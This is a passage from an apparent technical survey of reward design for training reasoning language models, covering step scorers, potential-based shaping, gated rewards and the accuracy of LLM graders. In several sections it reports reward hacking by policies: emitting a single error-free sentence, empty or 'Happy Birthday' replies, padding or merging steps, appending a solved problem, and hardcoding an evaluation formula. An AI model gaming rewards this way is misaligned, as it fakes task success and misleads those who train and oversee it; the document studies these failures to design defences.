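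Stronger models had the problem too. On 32 questions where all of the small model's correct answers were unsound, the share of unsound solutions ranged from 4 of 29 for GPT-5 to 12 of 25 for o4-mini. These models are now old and the questions were chosen to be difficult in this way, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models do this on ordinary problems.

Mang and colleagues then replaced the right-or-wrong reward with a score from 0 to 10. A second model scored each whole solution against a list of criteria for that problem. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the share of AIME 2024 problems for which the model produced at least one sound solution rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, probably because longer solutions left more room for small mistakes. One weakness is that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria, scored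 the grader's training examples, and judged the final solutions. Human checks found no bias toward the new model, but a judge from another model family would have been more convincing.

### Three ways to value a step

People can label a step right or wrong. A program can instead have the model continue from that step many times and record how often it reaches the right answer. A third method credits the step with the change in that success rate from before the step to after it.

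Suppose a model solves the pool problem half the time. The response with the slip might then look like this.

| Step | Human label | Success rate afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The pool gains 4 − 1 = 3 an hour." | Right | 80% | +0.30 |
| "60 ÷ 3 = 30 hours." | Wrong | 5% | −0.75 |
| "60 kilowatt-hours cost €18." | Depends on the labelling rules | 0% | −0.05 |

All three methods find the error, but they treat filler differently. If the response repeats that the pool gains 3 an hour, the label is "right" again and the success rate is still 80%, but the change in success rate is 0. A scheme that adds up labels or success rates therefore rewards the repetition.

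Labellers and success rates also differ on the lucky guess. A careful labeller would reject "the leak adds some, so say 20" because nothing supports it. But most continuations succeed once the right number has been written, so this step would get a high success rate and a large increase over the previous step. A grader can use success rates to find the step where a solution went wrong, but not to detect a right answer that has no support.

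Measuring success rates also takes a lot of computation. Sampling sixteen continuations from each of two intermediate points in eight responses means generating 256 extra solutions for a single question, and the estimate of +0.30 in the table would still have a standard error of about 0.16. Developers therefore usually train a model to predict the labels or the success rates. Researchers call this a process reward model, though "step scorer" is a shorter name.

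### From human labels to DeepSeek-R1 and back

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first large comparison between rewarding only final answers and giving feedback on each step, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Rewarding only final answers produced about as many correct answers and needed fewer labels. Sound reasoning, however, required step feedback or a scorer that imitated it. Their best system made reasoning errors in 3.4% of its solutions with a correct answer, compared with 14.0% in the best earlier work.

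In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected a much larger set of human labels, PRM800K. It has 800,000 step labels but covers only 12,000 problems (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, *ScalePRM*, 2025). Lightman and colleagues used a scorer trained on these labels to pick the best of up to 1,860 solutions to each problem. Its picks were right on 78.2% of a sample of MATH problems, compared with 72.4% for a scorer trained on final results and 69.6% for majority voting.

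But they used the scorer only to choose between finished solutions, never to train the model that wrote them. A scorer that chooses well can still fail as a reward, because a policy in training keeps producing new kinds of text until some of it scores higher than it should.

DeepSeek trained its R1 model (2025) without step scorers, which it listed among its unsuccessful attempts. Its reasons were that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to label reliably in large numbers, and that a learned scorer invites reward hacking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that right-or-wrong rewards with a small format term were enough to produce long and effective reasoning.

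Rahman and colleagues later got better results with a scorer than without one. A 32-billion-parameter model checked every step of a solution 16 times, and the majority verdicts became the labels for training a 14-billion-parameter scorer. A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics sets when trained against this scorer, compared with 43.9% when trained with the right-or-wrong reward, although the scorer had no access to reference answers.

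This is weaker evidence for step rewards than it looks, because the reward in that run was only the scorer's final yes or no on the whole solution. The scorer's reasoning mattered more, since a version that judged each step without explaining its verdicts reached only 44.1%. Making the share of correct steps count for 40% of the reward gave the worst result of the four ways Rahman and colleagues tried to use the scorer.

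The best of the four methods used step labels to filter a response's advantage, not as direct rewards. It kept the advantage only at steps where the label agreed with it, so training reinforced the correct steps of accepted solutions, discouraged the wrong steps of rejected ones, and ignored the rest. It averaged 44.0% on three of the sets, compared with 41.1% for training on the verdict alone. In the pool example, training would no longer penalize the correct first step of the response with the slip.

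### What a policy does to a step scorer

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME problems with a step scorer's output as its only reward. They did this with two public scorers.

The Skywork scorer predicts the chance of success at each step, and the reward was its prediction at the last step. During training the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To see what the scorer was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues reworded solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained policy scored 0.25, so about 43% of the gain came from wording alone. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but hardly any of it came from correct mathematics.

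The Qwen scorer looks for the first error, and the reward was the lowest score it gave to any reasoning step. Within 100 training steps, the policy always wrote a single sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Because that sentence contains no error, the policy received a perfect reward of 1.0, even though its accuracy was 0%.

AIME problems are far too hard for such a small model, so it had few legitimate ways to raise its score. But the scorers also had weaknesses that were visible before training. Inserting a false assumption into a solution lowered the Skywork score by only 0.15 on average, and deleting the question lowered the Qwen score by only 0.07.

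*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used easier problems and larger policies, and traced much of the trouble to adding up step scores. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for a step is the sum of all rewards from that point on. In one example, three planning steps with good scores came before six calculation steps, several of them wrong. Summing the scores strongly encouraged planning and discouraged calculating, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything, and training collapsed at training step 25.

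Their remedy is to score a solution by its weakest step. If $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the step scores and step $w$ has the lowest, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t \le w \\ 0 & t > w. \end{cases}$$

Under this rule, extra good steps add nothing, and steps after the worst one are neither rewarded nor penalized. Training was stable for over 200 steps and matched the accuracy of training with the right-or-wrong reward in about 30% of the time. Around step 270, the policy exploited this scorer too, with empty responses or ones such as "Happy Birthday." The scorer processes text from left to right, so its score for such a line can't reflect that nothing follows.

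Checking some answers did help. Cheng and colleagues added a right-or-wrong reward on 10% of the problems and used only the step scorer on the rest. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained this way averaged 53.3% accuracy over five problem sets, compared with 49.3% for the scorer alone and 48.3% for checked answers on every problem. Nearly all of that gain came from one set of 40 competition problems, and on the other four sets the three methods were within a point of each other on average. For a general model of the same size, the gain over checking every answer was smaller (47.6% against 43.8%) but was spread over four of the five sets. The finding that a few reference answers stabilize training seems more reliable than the finding that step scores beat checking every answer.

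Other tricks depend on how the scheme counts steps:

- When Rahman and colleagues paid for the share of right steps, the policy split simple operations into many trivial ones, which diluted any wrong step.
- When they divided the step rewards by the number of steps, the policy put its whole solution into one step.
- Without strict rules about format, the policy appended an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The scorer graded that one and gave full marks.
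- In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that earned credit for making the same criticisms as human reviewers learned to repeat identical criticisms.

### Payments that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell published a general remedy for padding in 1999, for reinforcement learning of any kind. The designer gives each state of an attempt a potential $\Phi$, a number for how promising it is, and pays only for changes in the potential:

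$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is everything written before step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, usually 1 for language models. With $\gamma = 1$, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the step rewards over an attempt add up to $\Phi(s_{\text{end}}) - \Phi(s_{\text{start}})$. If every finished attempt has a potential of 0, this sum is the same for all attempts at a question and can't change which of them scores best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other step reward changes the best policy in some environment.

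In the pool problem, suppose the potential starts at 0, rises to 0.3 once the response has found the net rate of 3 an hour, rises to 0.6 once it has also found the time of 20 hours, and returns to 0 when the response ends. A sound three-step solution then gets +0.3, +0.3 and −0.6 for its steps, plus 1 for the result. The alternative in the table gives 0.3 for every step that looks right, plus 1 for the result.

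| Attempt | Paid per good step | Paid for changes in potential |
|---|---|---|
| Sound solution in three steps | 1.9 | 1 |
| The same, with the net rate repeated ten more times | 4.9 | 1 |
| The same, but withdraws the 20 hours and finds it again five times | 3.4 | 1 |
| Finds the net rate, repeats it ten times, then answers wrongly | 3.3 | 0 |
| Finds the net rate, then slips | 0.3 | 0 |

When every good step earns a reward, a padded wrong answer can score higher than a concise right one. A potential measures how promising the current state is, and the reward can instead be the change in that potential. Repeating a step then earns nothing, and withdrawing a result loses exactly as much reward as finding it again earns.

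Because the rewards for progress cancel out, a failed attempt also gets no net reward from them. They would have no effect in standard GRPO, which gives every word in a response the same advantage. They help only if the algorithm assigns credit to each step separately.

One natural potential is the model's success rate from the current point. The step rewards for the response with the slip are then the changes in the earlier table: +0.30, −0.75 and −0.05. They add up to −0.50, which is the response's ordinary advantage, a reward of 0 minus an average of 0.50. So this method divides the ordinary advantage among the steps according to how much each one changed the chance of success. Training then encourages the correct first step even though the response as a whole failed. If the success rates are exact, the updates are the same on average as with the right-or-wrong reward, but less noisy.

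Using estimated success rates can give credit to the wrong steps, but a response still can't raise its total by adding filler. Lucky guesses remain a problem because a potential based on success doesn't penalize them.

### Partial credit along a reference solution

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives failed attempts credit for partial progress. The method extracts a list of intermediate results from a reference solution. The measure $\phi$ counts how many of these a response has reached, and each segment of the response earns the increase in $\phi$. A response that reaches the final answer gets credit for every point on the list, even if it took a shortcut or another route.

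The leftover credit doesn't cancel, so the 1999 guarantee no longer applies. Fu and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, that the best policies are the same as under the right-or-wrong reward if some policy reaches the right answer with certainty.

Suppose the pool solution is graded with one point each for the net rate, the time and the cost. One policy gets the final answer right 60% of the time, earning all three points, and otherwise earns none, so it averages 1.8. Another always finds the rate and the time but never the cost, so it averages 2 and outscores the first policy without ever getting the final answer right. A policy that is always right would score 3, but a limited model, or one with too few tokens to finish, may be unable to achieve that.

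Fu and colleagues tested the method on synthetic word problems that require chains of calculations of adjustable length. A Gemini model counted the points reached. They also tried a conventional step reward, in which a Gemini model judged whether each segment was logically consistent. The table gives success rates after equal amounts of training.

| Reward | Chain of 8 | Chain of 16 | Chain of 24 |
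|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Logical consistency of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Points reached, one payment per response | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points reached, paid by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Rewarding each segment worked much better than the right-or-wrong reward on long chains, where complete solutions were rare, but no better on short ones. The consistency reward did worse than the right-or-wrong reward at every length, presumably because a segment can be perfectly logical without bringing the solution closer to the answer.

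The gains on ordinary mathematics were smaller. On held-out problems of the kind used in training, the method scored 45.9%, compared with 44.1% for GRPO with the right-or-wrong reward, but on AIME 2025 it scored lower, 53.5% against 56.0%. It helped more on problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts, where it beat the best alternative. On those problems, training with a limit of 4,000 tokens worked better than training with 8,000. With 8,000 tokens, the policy had barely enough room to complete a solution, and it learned to stop reasoning early and guess. With 4,000 it couldn't finish, so it could earn credit only by making progress.

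The method still relies on a judge to decide which points a response has reached. Fu and colleagues check the judge without human labels. They give the policy increasingly long opening sections of the reference solution, let it continue from each, and compare its success rate with the judge's count of points reached. The two should rise together. Fu and colleagues used this check to choose the judge's instructions, which raised the rank correlation between success rate and count from 0.77 to 0.86.

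### Matching steps directly

When reference solutions contain simple calculations, a script can check the steps without a judge. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, did this on GSM8K with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They mixed the step reward with the right-or-wrong reward in different proportions.

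| Weight on steps | Weight on result | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

Step rewards clearly helped this small model find right answers. The comparison slightly favours them, because the last calculation in a reference solution usually gives the final answer, so they also reward a correct result. Step rewards also require full worked solutions, while the right-or-wrong reward requires only the answers.

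The effect on the reasoning was less encouraging. The paper's figures contradict the abstract's claim that step rewards produced more valid steps. On 45 test questions, 22% of the solutions from the model trained on steps alone were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the model trained on results and 60% for the model trained with weights of 0.9 on steps and 0.1 on results. The solutions from the model trained on steps alone also differed most from the reference length. The sample is small, but these findings fit the pattern of padding and suggest that even a small weight on the result may keep a solution coherent.

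The choice of which steps to reward also matters. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to choose the largest set of activities that don't overlap in time. The standard method sorts the activities by finishing time, then takes each one in order if it fits. When the reward depended only on the sorting, accuracy fell to nearly 0% because the model gave the sorted list as its answer.

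Alam and Rastogi rewarded only sorting at the start of training, then switched to a reward for the final number. Sorting is a necessary first step of the method, but it isn't the task itself. When they switched after 10 updates, the model recovered. After 20 it struggled, and after 30 it no longer improved even on its training problems. Adding the sorting reward to rewards for the answer and the schedule did no harm, but it didn't improve the sorting.

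They also tested prefix credit, which rewards the final sequence of activities up to its first mistake, not the reasoning. It did about as well as requiring the exact sequence, with majority votes over 256 attempts giving the right schedule 71% and 72% of the time. On a second task, finding the longest increasing series in a list of numbers, prefix credit gave more correct lengths (70% against 63%) but slightly fewer correct series (40% against 42%). So a model can get better at reporting the length of the series without getting better at finding the series itself.

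### Progress markers for agents

A model that writes and runs programs leaves evidence of progress that is easier to check than an argument. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write code that trains another model, using tasks from the competition site Kaggle. Most early programs crashed, some while loading the data and some just before saving a finished result, and the score on the test data did not distinguish between these failures.

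Before each program ran, a separate copy of the model inserted print statements such as "loaded data" at the main stages. A script then searched the output for these markers. A failed program started at −10 and gained 0.1 for each marker it reached, while a valid submission earned its real score, usually between −1 and 1. A program that reached five markers and then crashed would still get −9.5, so partial progress could not earn nearly as much as a valid submission.

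On three tasks, average scores rose faster with the markers. Without them, more runs failed to produce a valid submission. On one task, a policy trained without the markers used no machine learning. Instead, it coded the evaluation formula directly and searched the test input for the best phrase.

The copy that inserts the markers doesn't learn from the reward. Yang and colleagues argue that this is essential, because an agent that wrote its own markers could print "loaded data" without loading anything. They didn't test this, but the reward would give the agent a clear incentive to do it. Keeping the copy separate may not be enough, since the agent's own code can print the same words. It would be safer to include a random string in the inserted markers, change it every run, and count only lines that contain it.

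### Paying for steps only when the result is right

The strictest protection is a gate that counts the quality of the reasoning only if the final result is right. Filler and polished nonsense then earn nothing unless they come with a correct answer. Agrawal and colleagues argue that step scores should supplement the verifier in this way instead of replacing it, because the scores come from a learned model that may be biased or open to hacking.

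*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run that added separate rewards for good reasoning behaviour to the reward for correctness, and gave them even when the answer was wrong. At step 1,302, the total reward was still rising while accuracy fell. The paper recommends making the extra rewards depend on a correct answer, since changing their weights would only move the problem elsewhere.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, applied a gate to programming. Leaving out a term for format, their reward is

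$$R = R_{\text{result}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{result}} = 1]\; q,$$

where $q$ is a scorer's mark between 0 and 1 for the reasoning. For a 7-billion-parameter model, average performance on the benchmarks was 58.5%, compared with 54.9% for the right-or-wrong reward and 50.4% before training. The scorer itself was mediocre. Given pairs of better and worse reasoning about programming problems, it chose the better one only 62.6% of the time. That it helped anyway suggests that a gate can make even a fairly unreliable scorer usable.

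The gate also restores a signal when all eight responses to a question are right, because differences in $q$ still favour the better reasoning.

Designers combine the result and the reasoning in different ways, which affects how much credit a lucky guess earns. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) rewards a correct response only for its reasoning. *StructReward* (2026) gives a weight of 0.25 to a right result and 0.75 to a right result reached by steps that match a reference. The table applies these formulas to the seven pool responses, again without format and similar terms, using assumed reasoning marks of 0.9 for the sound solution, 0.8 for the one with stated doubt, and 0.2 for the lucky guess.

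| Advantage of | Right-or-wrong | ReCode | StructReward | SCOPE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution | +0.57 | +1.20 | +0.61 | +0.63 |
| Stated doubt | +0.57 | +1.10 | +0.54 | +0.53 |
| Lucky guess | +0.57 | +0.50 | +0.09 | −0.07 |
| Each of the four others | −0.43 | −0.70 | −0.31 | −0.27 |

If a bonus for reasoning is added to the reward for the result, training still encourages the lucky guess in this group, though less than the sound solution. It would discourage the guess only in groups where most responses are both right and well reasoned. If the mark for reasoning replaces the reward for the result, training discourages the guess even in this group. However, the scorer's mistakes then matter more, because an unusual but valid solution with a low mark could also end up below average.

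The response with the slip still earns 0 under all of these formulas. Fan and colleagues noticed such cases in their data, where the reasoning was good but the program failed because it lacked an import statement. On hard questions, where correct results are rare, a gated reward is no better than the right-or-wrong reward.

*SCOPE-RL* deals with this by training in two stages. The first breaks problems into parts and gives credit for how far a response gets, which produces a signal even when all the final answers in a group are wrong. The second returns to the original problems and applies the gate. This resembles the schedule that worked for the Manufactoria puzzles. A model can still exploit the step credit in the first stage using the tricks described above, so it is safest to end that stage once correct answers appear regularly.

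## How accurately automated graders award partial credit

Schemes that give credit for reasoning or loosely worded results usually use a second language model as the grader. Before training a policy on the grader's marks, a designer should know how closely they match an expert's marks on ordinary responses, meaning ones not optimized to score well.

### Why the usual measures flatter a grader

Exact agreement is the share of responses to which the grader and the expert give the same mark. The average error is the average gap between their marks in points, ignoring direction. The bias is the same average with the sign kept, so a positive bias means that the grader overpays. Research on automated marking mostly reports quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large gaps more heavily and corrects for agreement by chance:

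$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between the two marks}}{\text{average squared gap if the grader's marks were shuffled}}$$

It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for marks that have nothing to do with the expert's.

Suppose an expert scores 100 responses from 0 to 4. Forty get 0, forty get 4, ten get 1 and ten get 3. A grader scores every 0 and 4 correctly, but it picks randomly between 1 and 3 for the other twenty and gets half of each right.

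| Measure | All 100 responses | The 20 with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 90% | 50% |
| Average error | 0.2 points | 1.0 point |
| Weighted kappa | 0.94 | 0 |

For all 100 responses, the average squared gap is 0.4, and shuffling the scores would raise it to 6.8, so kappa is 1 − 0.4/6.8 = 0.94. Many pairs of human markers agree less well. But the grader does no better than chance on the twenty responses that need partial credit, and those are the reason to use a grader, since an outcome verifier can often identify fully correct results with very little computation.

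Correlation also fails to detect constant errors. A grader that adds a point to every mark correlates perfectly with the expert but is never right. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) prefers kappa for this reason. A constant surplus is harmless in GRPO training, which subtracts the group's average, but a surplus that only some responses to a question get does harm.

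### Exams, short answers and essays

The largest recent test on exams shows a milder form of the pattern seen with the coin-tossing grader. In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 use the official marking schemes to mark 520 handwritten scripts, which contained 7,058 separately marked parts. The scripts came from two stages of India's Physics Olympiad selection and a university quantum mechanics exam.

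The model's total marks had correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 with the official ones. In the final selection for the national team, its top five candidates were the official five. The marks for single parts were less accurate:

| Official mark for the part | Grader also gave zero, partial or full marks | Grader gave exactly the same mark |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 80% | 80% |
| Partial | 86% | 33% |
| Full | 87% | 87% |

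Marks usually go up in half-mark steps, so many of the errors were small. When both graders gave partial credit, their marks differed by 0.72 on average. The totals look much better because the grading errors for each candidate partly cancel over dozens of parts. In training, the reward is one mark for one response, so the figures for single parts are the relevant ones.

The grader also tended to give too many marks. When it gave partial credit to work that officially received zero, it awarded about one mark on average. Pathak and colleagues found that it often awarded these marks for plausible symbols, tables or diagram features, and that it sometimes gave too much credit for a correct-looking final answer despite serious errors in the reasoning.

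Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, found a similar split at University College London. Several models marked flawless handwritten scripts with almost no error, but all of them made larger errors on flawed scripts and were slightly generous. One student used 0.16 metres where the question gave 0.15. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a small slip and gave 4 out of 5, while the human marker gave 1. Donaldson and colleagues concede that another human might have disagreed with that mark.

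In one experiment, newer models marked 54 typed solutions written by an older model. Gemini 3.0 Pro's and ChatGPT-5.1's marks both had a correlation of 0.92 with the human marks. But straight lines fitted to the marks predict that ChatGPT-5.1 would give 31% to a solution that a human would give zero, compared with 10% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Models with the same correlation can therefore differ a lot in how much credit they give bad work.

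Instructions can also bias graders toward giving too little credit. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, had six models mark a discrete mathematics exam taken by 28 students. When the prompt demanded explicit evidence and complete justification, the models gave too little credit for valid partial reasoning. A more lenient prompt reduced the average error for all six models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the error in the total fell from 12.7 points to 8.0, but its correlation with the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. With so few students, the drop in correlation may be due to chance. Still, it illustrates the risk that adjusting a prompt until the average mark looks right will worsen the order of the responses, which GRPO depends on.

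Short answers are easier to grade automatically when the question allows little variation. Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, cite a 2024 study in which a language model matched human raters on nine of ten items from a US national mathematics test. The tenth item had an ambiguous answer format, which the human raters interpreted inconsistently.

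Essays can be much harder to grade automatically. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) compared models with human markers on university essays, using criteria such as originality and feasibility. Agreement was no better than chance, with weighted kappas between −0.04 and 0.02.

The longer history of essay scoring also gives designers reason to be wary of high agreement figures. Programs such as *e-rater*, which helped score large tests such as the TOEFL and the GRE, predicted human marks from features of the language and agreed with trained raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. Critics, including Les Perelman in 2014, then showed that some of these systems rewarded length and advanced vocabulary regardless of what the essay said. Ordinary agreement statistics couldn't reveal this because length and vocabulary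 were correlated with quality in the essays students normally wrote.

### How well experts agree with each other

An automated grader can't reliably agree with experts more closely than the experts agree with each other, and experts often disagree about partial credit. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, several experts independently marked answers to 18 questions. They agreed on whether the final result was correct in 93.7% of comparisons. When they marked overall progress on a scale from 0 to 3, they gave the same mark in only 56.2% of comparisons, although their marks were within one point of each other in 89.6%. In 66.7% of comparisons, they agreed on whether a response contained incorrect logic.

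The marking scheme seems to explain part of the disagreement. Tang and colleagues had four physics instructors mark exam answers and computed the intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability that is 1 when all markers agree. With a rubric for judging each skill overall, it was 0.92 for clearly good or bad answers and 0.28 for middling ones. With a checklist of specific steps, applied to different answers, it was 0.89 for middling ones. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 0.28 comes from three answers of similar quality, and the correlation drops when answers are similar even if the markers are just as careful.

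Pathak and colleagues have better evidence that specific criteria help a model. One exam question required a diagram and a description of a quantum search algorithm. The original scheme gave one mark for a correct diagram and two for a detailed mathematical description, and left incomplete answers to the examiner's judgment. GPT-5.5 gave one student 2 out of 3 for a plausible sketch of the wrong kind of diagram, but the official mark was 0.5. After the researchers split the three marks into five explicit items, the model also gave 0.5. Across all 40 scripts, exact agreement with the official marks on this question rose from 15% to 45%, and the average error fell from 1.1 marks to 0.4. The researchers wrote the new items after seeing the disagreements on these same scripts, so the gain on a new exam would probably be smaller.

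Giving a grader an example answer is riskier than giving it criteria. When Tang and colleagues showed GPT-4o one full-mark answer along with the checklist, its marks for middling work became erratic. Instructors had given one such answer an average of 14.5 out of 20. GPT-4o gave it 9 to 13 without the example and 3 to 6 with it. GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones may not react this way, but it is easy to test an example before relying on it.

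### Proofs on a scale from 0 to 7

Benchmarks of competition proofs probably come closest to what a grader would face in training, because most of these benchmarks use proofs written by language models. Mathematical olympiads score each proof from 0 to 7.

Models are good at coarser judgments, such as whether a final answer or a proof is right. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared final answers with reference answers and agreed with human markers on 98.9% of 800 answers. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) contains over 5,000 proofs that humans marked as right or wrong. GPT-5 correctly judged 90.8% of proofs, about as well as the human judges.

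Automated graders did far worse with four grades than with two. Luong and colleagues built IMO-GradingBench from 1,000 expert-marked proofs, split about evenly among correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect. Given only the problem and the proof, the best of five models, OpenAI's o3, chose the right category 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. The proofs and models differ between these tests, so the drop isn't due to the finer scale alone.

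Luong and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.93 between a Gemini-based grader and experts on difficult proofs. That figure compares the average marks of 14 models, each over 30 problems, so grading errors that cancel out don't lower it, as with the exam totals. The grader also had a reference solution and marking guidelines.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, measured how much such material helps. Their benchmark, ProofBench, has 435 proofs by three models, with marks from five experts. When two experts marked the same proof, their marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. The table shows how close o3's marks came to the experts' marks. Its last column gives Kendall's τ, which compares how the grader and the expert rank the proofs of one problem. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if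 they are unrelated.

| What the grader gets besides the problem and proof | Average error | Within one point | Bias | Order (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 | 49.5% | +0.92 | 0.44 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 65.3% | +0.48 | 0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 72.8% | −0.38 | 0.48 |
| Both | 0.96 | 76.5% | −0.01 | 0.50 |

Most of the improvement came from the marking scheme. Without any supporting material, o3 scored weak proofs 1.7 points too high on average, apparently because it couldn't tell how much progress a failed attempt had made. The material improved o3's marks much more than its ranking of the proofs. Ranking (last column) matters most for training, and o3 gained only 0.06 there. Weaker graders gained more, with DeepSeek-R1 rising from 0.10 to 0.43.

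Averaging five runs of o3 raised τ from about 0.51 to 0.58. Taking the median gave slightly smaller errors but a lower τ of 0.54, perhaps because averages separate proofs that would otherwise tie. The average is therefore the better choice for a reward, even though a median looks more like a real mark.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from reference solutions, and the experts judged about 85% of them reasonable. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme, even one from the same model and prompt, its grades agreed less with those of the experts, who had used the original scheme. So some of the accuracy in the table comes from graders and experts sharing a convention about what each step is worth.

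Even imperfect partial marks can help choose between finished proofs. Ma and colleagues generated 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and had different graders pick the best one. Experts gave an average of 4.14 points to the proofs picked by a grader using a 0-to-7 scale, compared with 2.48 for those picked by a grader that only marked proofs right or wrong. The best available proofs averaged 4.62.

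### Proofs that are wrong in one place

o3 had almost no bias on ProofBench when it had both a reference solution and a marking scheme. Newer models did much worse on proofs built to mislead them. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted subtle errors that should each cost a specific number of points. This produced 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs. Two experts who marked them had a weighted kappa of 0.76 and gave exactly the same mark to 58%.

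No model reached a kappa of 0.70 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. In single attempts with the standard prompt, Gemini 3 Pro awarded an average of 1.35 points too many, Qwen3.5-27B 1.73 and Kimi-K2.5 2.24. DeepSeek-V4-Flash awarded an average of 0.69 points too few and agreed most closely with the experts.

The way these proofs were constructed probably explains much of the lenient grading. Apart from the damaged step, such a proof closely follows the reference solution, so a grader that looks for passages matching the reference will find nearly all of them. ProofBench's proofs were genuine attempts, and most of them failed in more obvious ways.

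Marking a proof repeatedly doesn't remove an error that every attempt shares. When Gemini 3 Pro marked each proof 16 times and the most frequent mark was used, its bias was still +1.38. Ospanov and colleagues instead had the model write a defence of each of the eight possible marks, then repeatedly judge how fair those defences were, judging the promising ones more often. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's bias to +0.34 and raised its kappa from 0.45 to 0.63. Qwen3.5-27B's kappa rose from 0.33 to 0.57, but its marks were now almost a point too low on average. The method needs a reference solution and many calls to the model for each mark, which may be too much computation for every response in a training run.

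None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Donaldson and colleagues compared only a handful of models, but found that those that solved more physics problems also tended to mark flawed scripts more accurately. Current graders may therefore well be more accurate than the ones tested.

### What earns too much and what earns too little

Ma and colleagues read 50 proofs on which their best grader, an ensemble of o3 runs, was repeatedly off by two points or more. It gave too many points to proofs that mirrored the structure of the marking scheme or used a sophisticated framework, even when the central claim was false. It also tended to treat a fatal logical error as a missing justification, which carries a much smaller deduction.

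Giving too little credit was about as common. The grader penalized early missteps in otherwise correct proofs, deducted points twice for the same flaw, or required justification for trivial steps. Luong and colleagues' grader sometimes scored correct but unconventional solutions too low.

A grader's accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the proof. With the full marking material, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own proofs 1.42 points too high on average, compared with 0.45 for DeepSeek-R1's proofs, and it scored o3's slightly too low. DeepSeek-R1 also overscored its own proofs the most, while o3 did not overscore its own. A designer who uses the same model as policy and grader should check for this bias first.

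Marking schemes can guard against some of these errors by listing what earns no credit. One ProofBench scheme gives no credit for merely stating a theorem, checking specific examples, or claiming without justification that a special case is enough. It also caps the total score, much like the gates on groups of software tests. For example, a proof that stops after its first main idea can earn at most 3 out of 7, and one with a flawed key lemma can earn at most 5.

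### Hedged and openly unfinished answers

A solver who says where they got stuck should earn at least as much credit as one who covers the same gap with a confident phrase, but there is little direct evidence on whether automated graders score this way. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested how wording such as "I'm not sure, but" affects judges of factual answers. Hedging hardly affected human judges, who were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones, but language models were biased against hedged answers. These were older models, and they judged answers as right or wrong instead of awarding partial credit.

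Together with the overpayment of plausible but empty work, this suggests that bluffing may pay under many graders, but published tests of partial-credit graders on openly unfinished work seem to be lacking. A designer can run one cheaply by taking correct solutions, removing a step and everything after it, and ending each in two ways. For the pool:

- "The pool gains 3 cubic metres an hour. I don't know how to get the time from this."
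- "The pool gains 3 cubic metres an hour. The time follows directly from the balance of flows, and the cost from the time."

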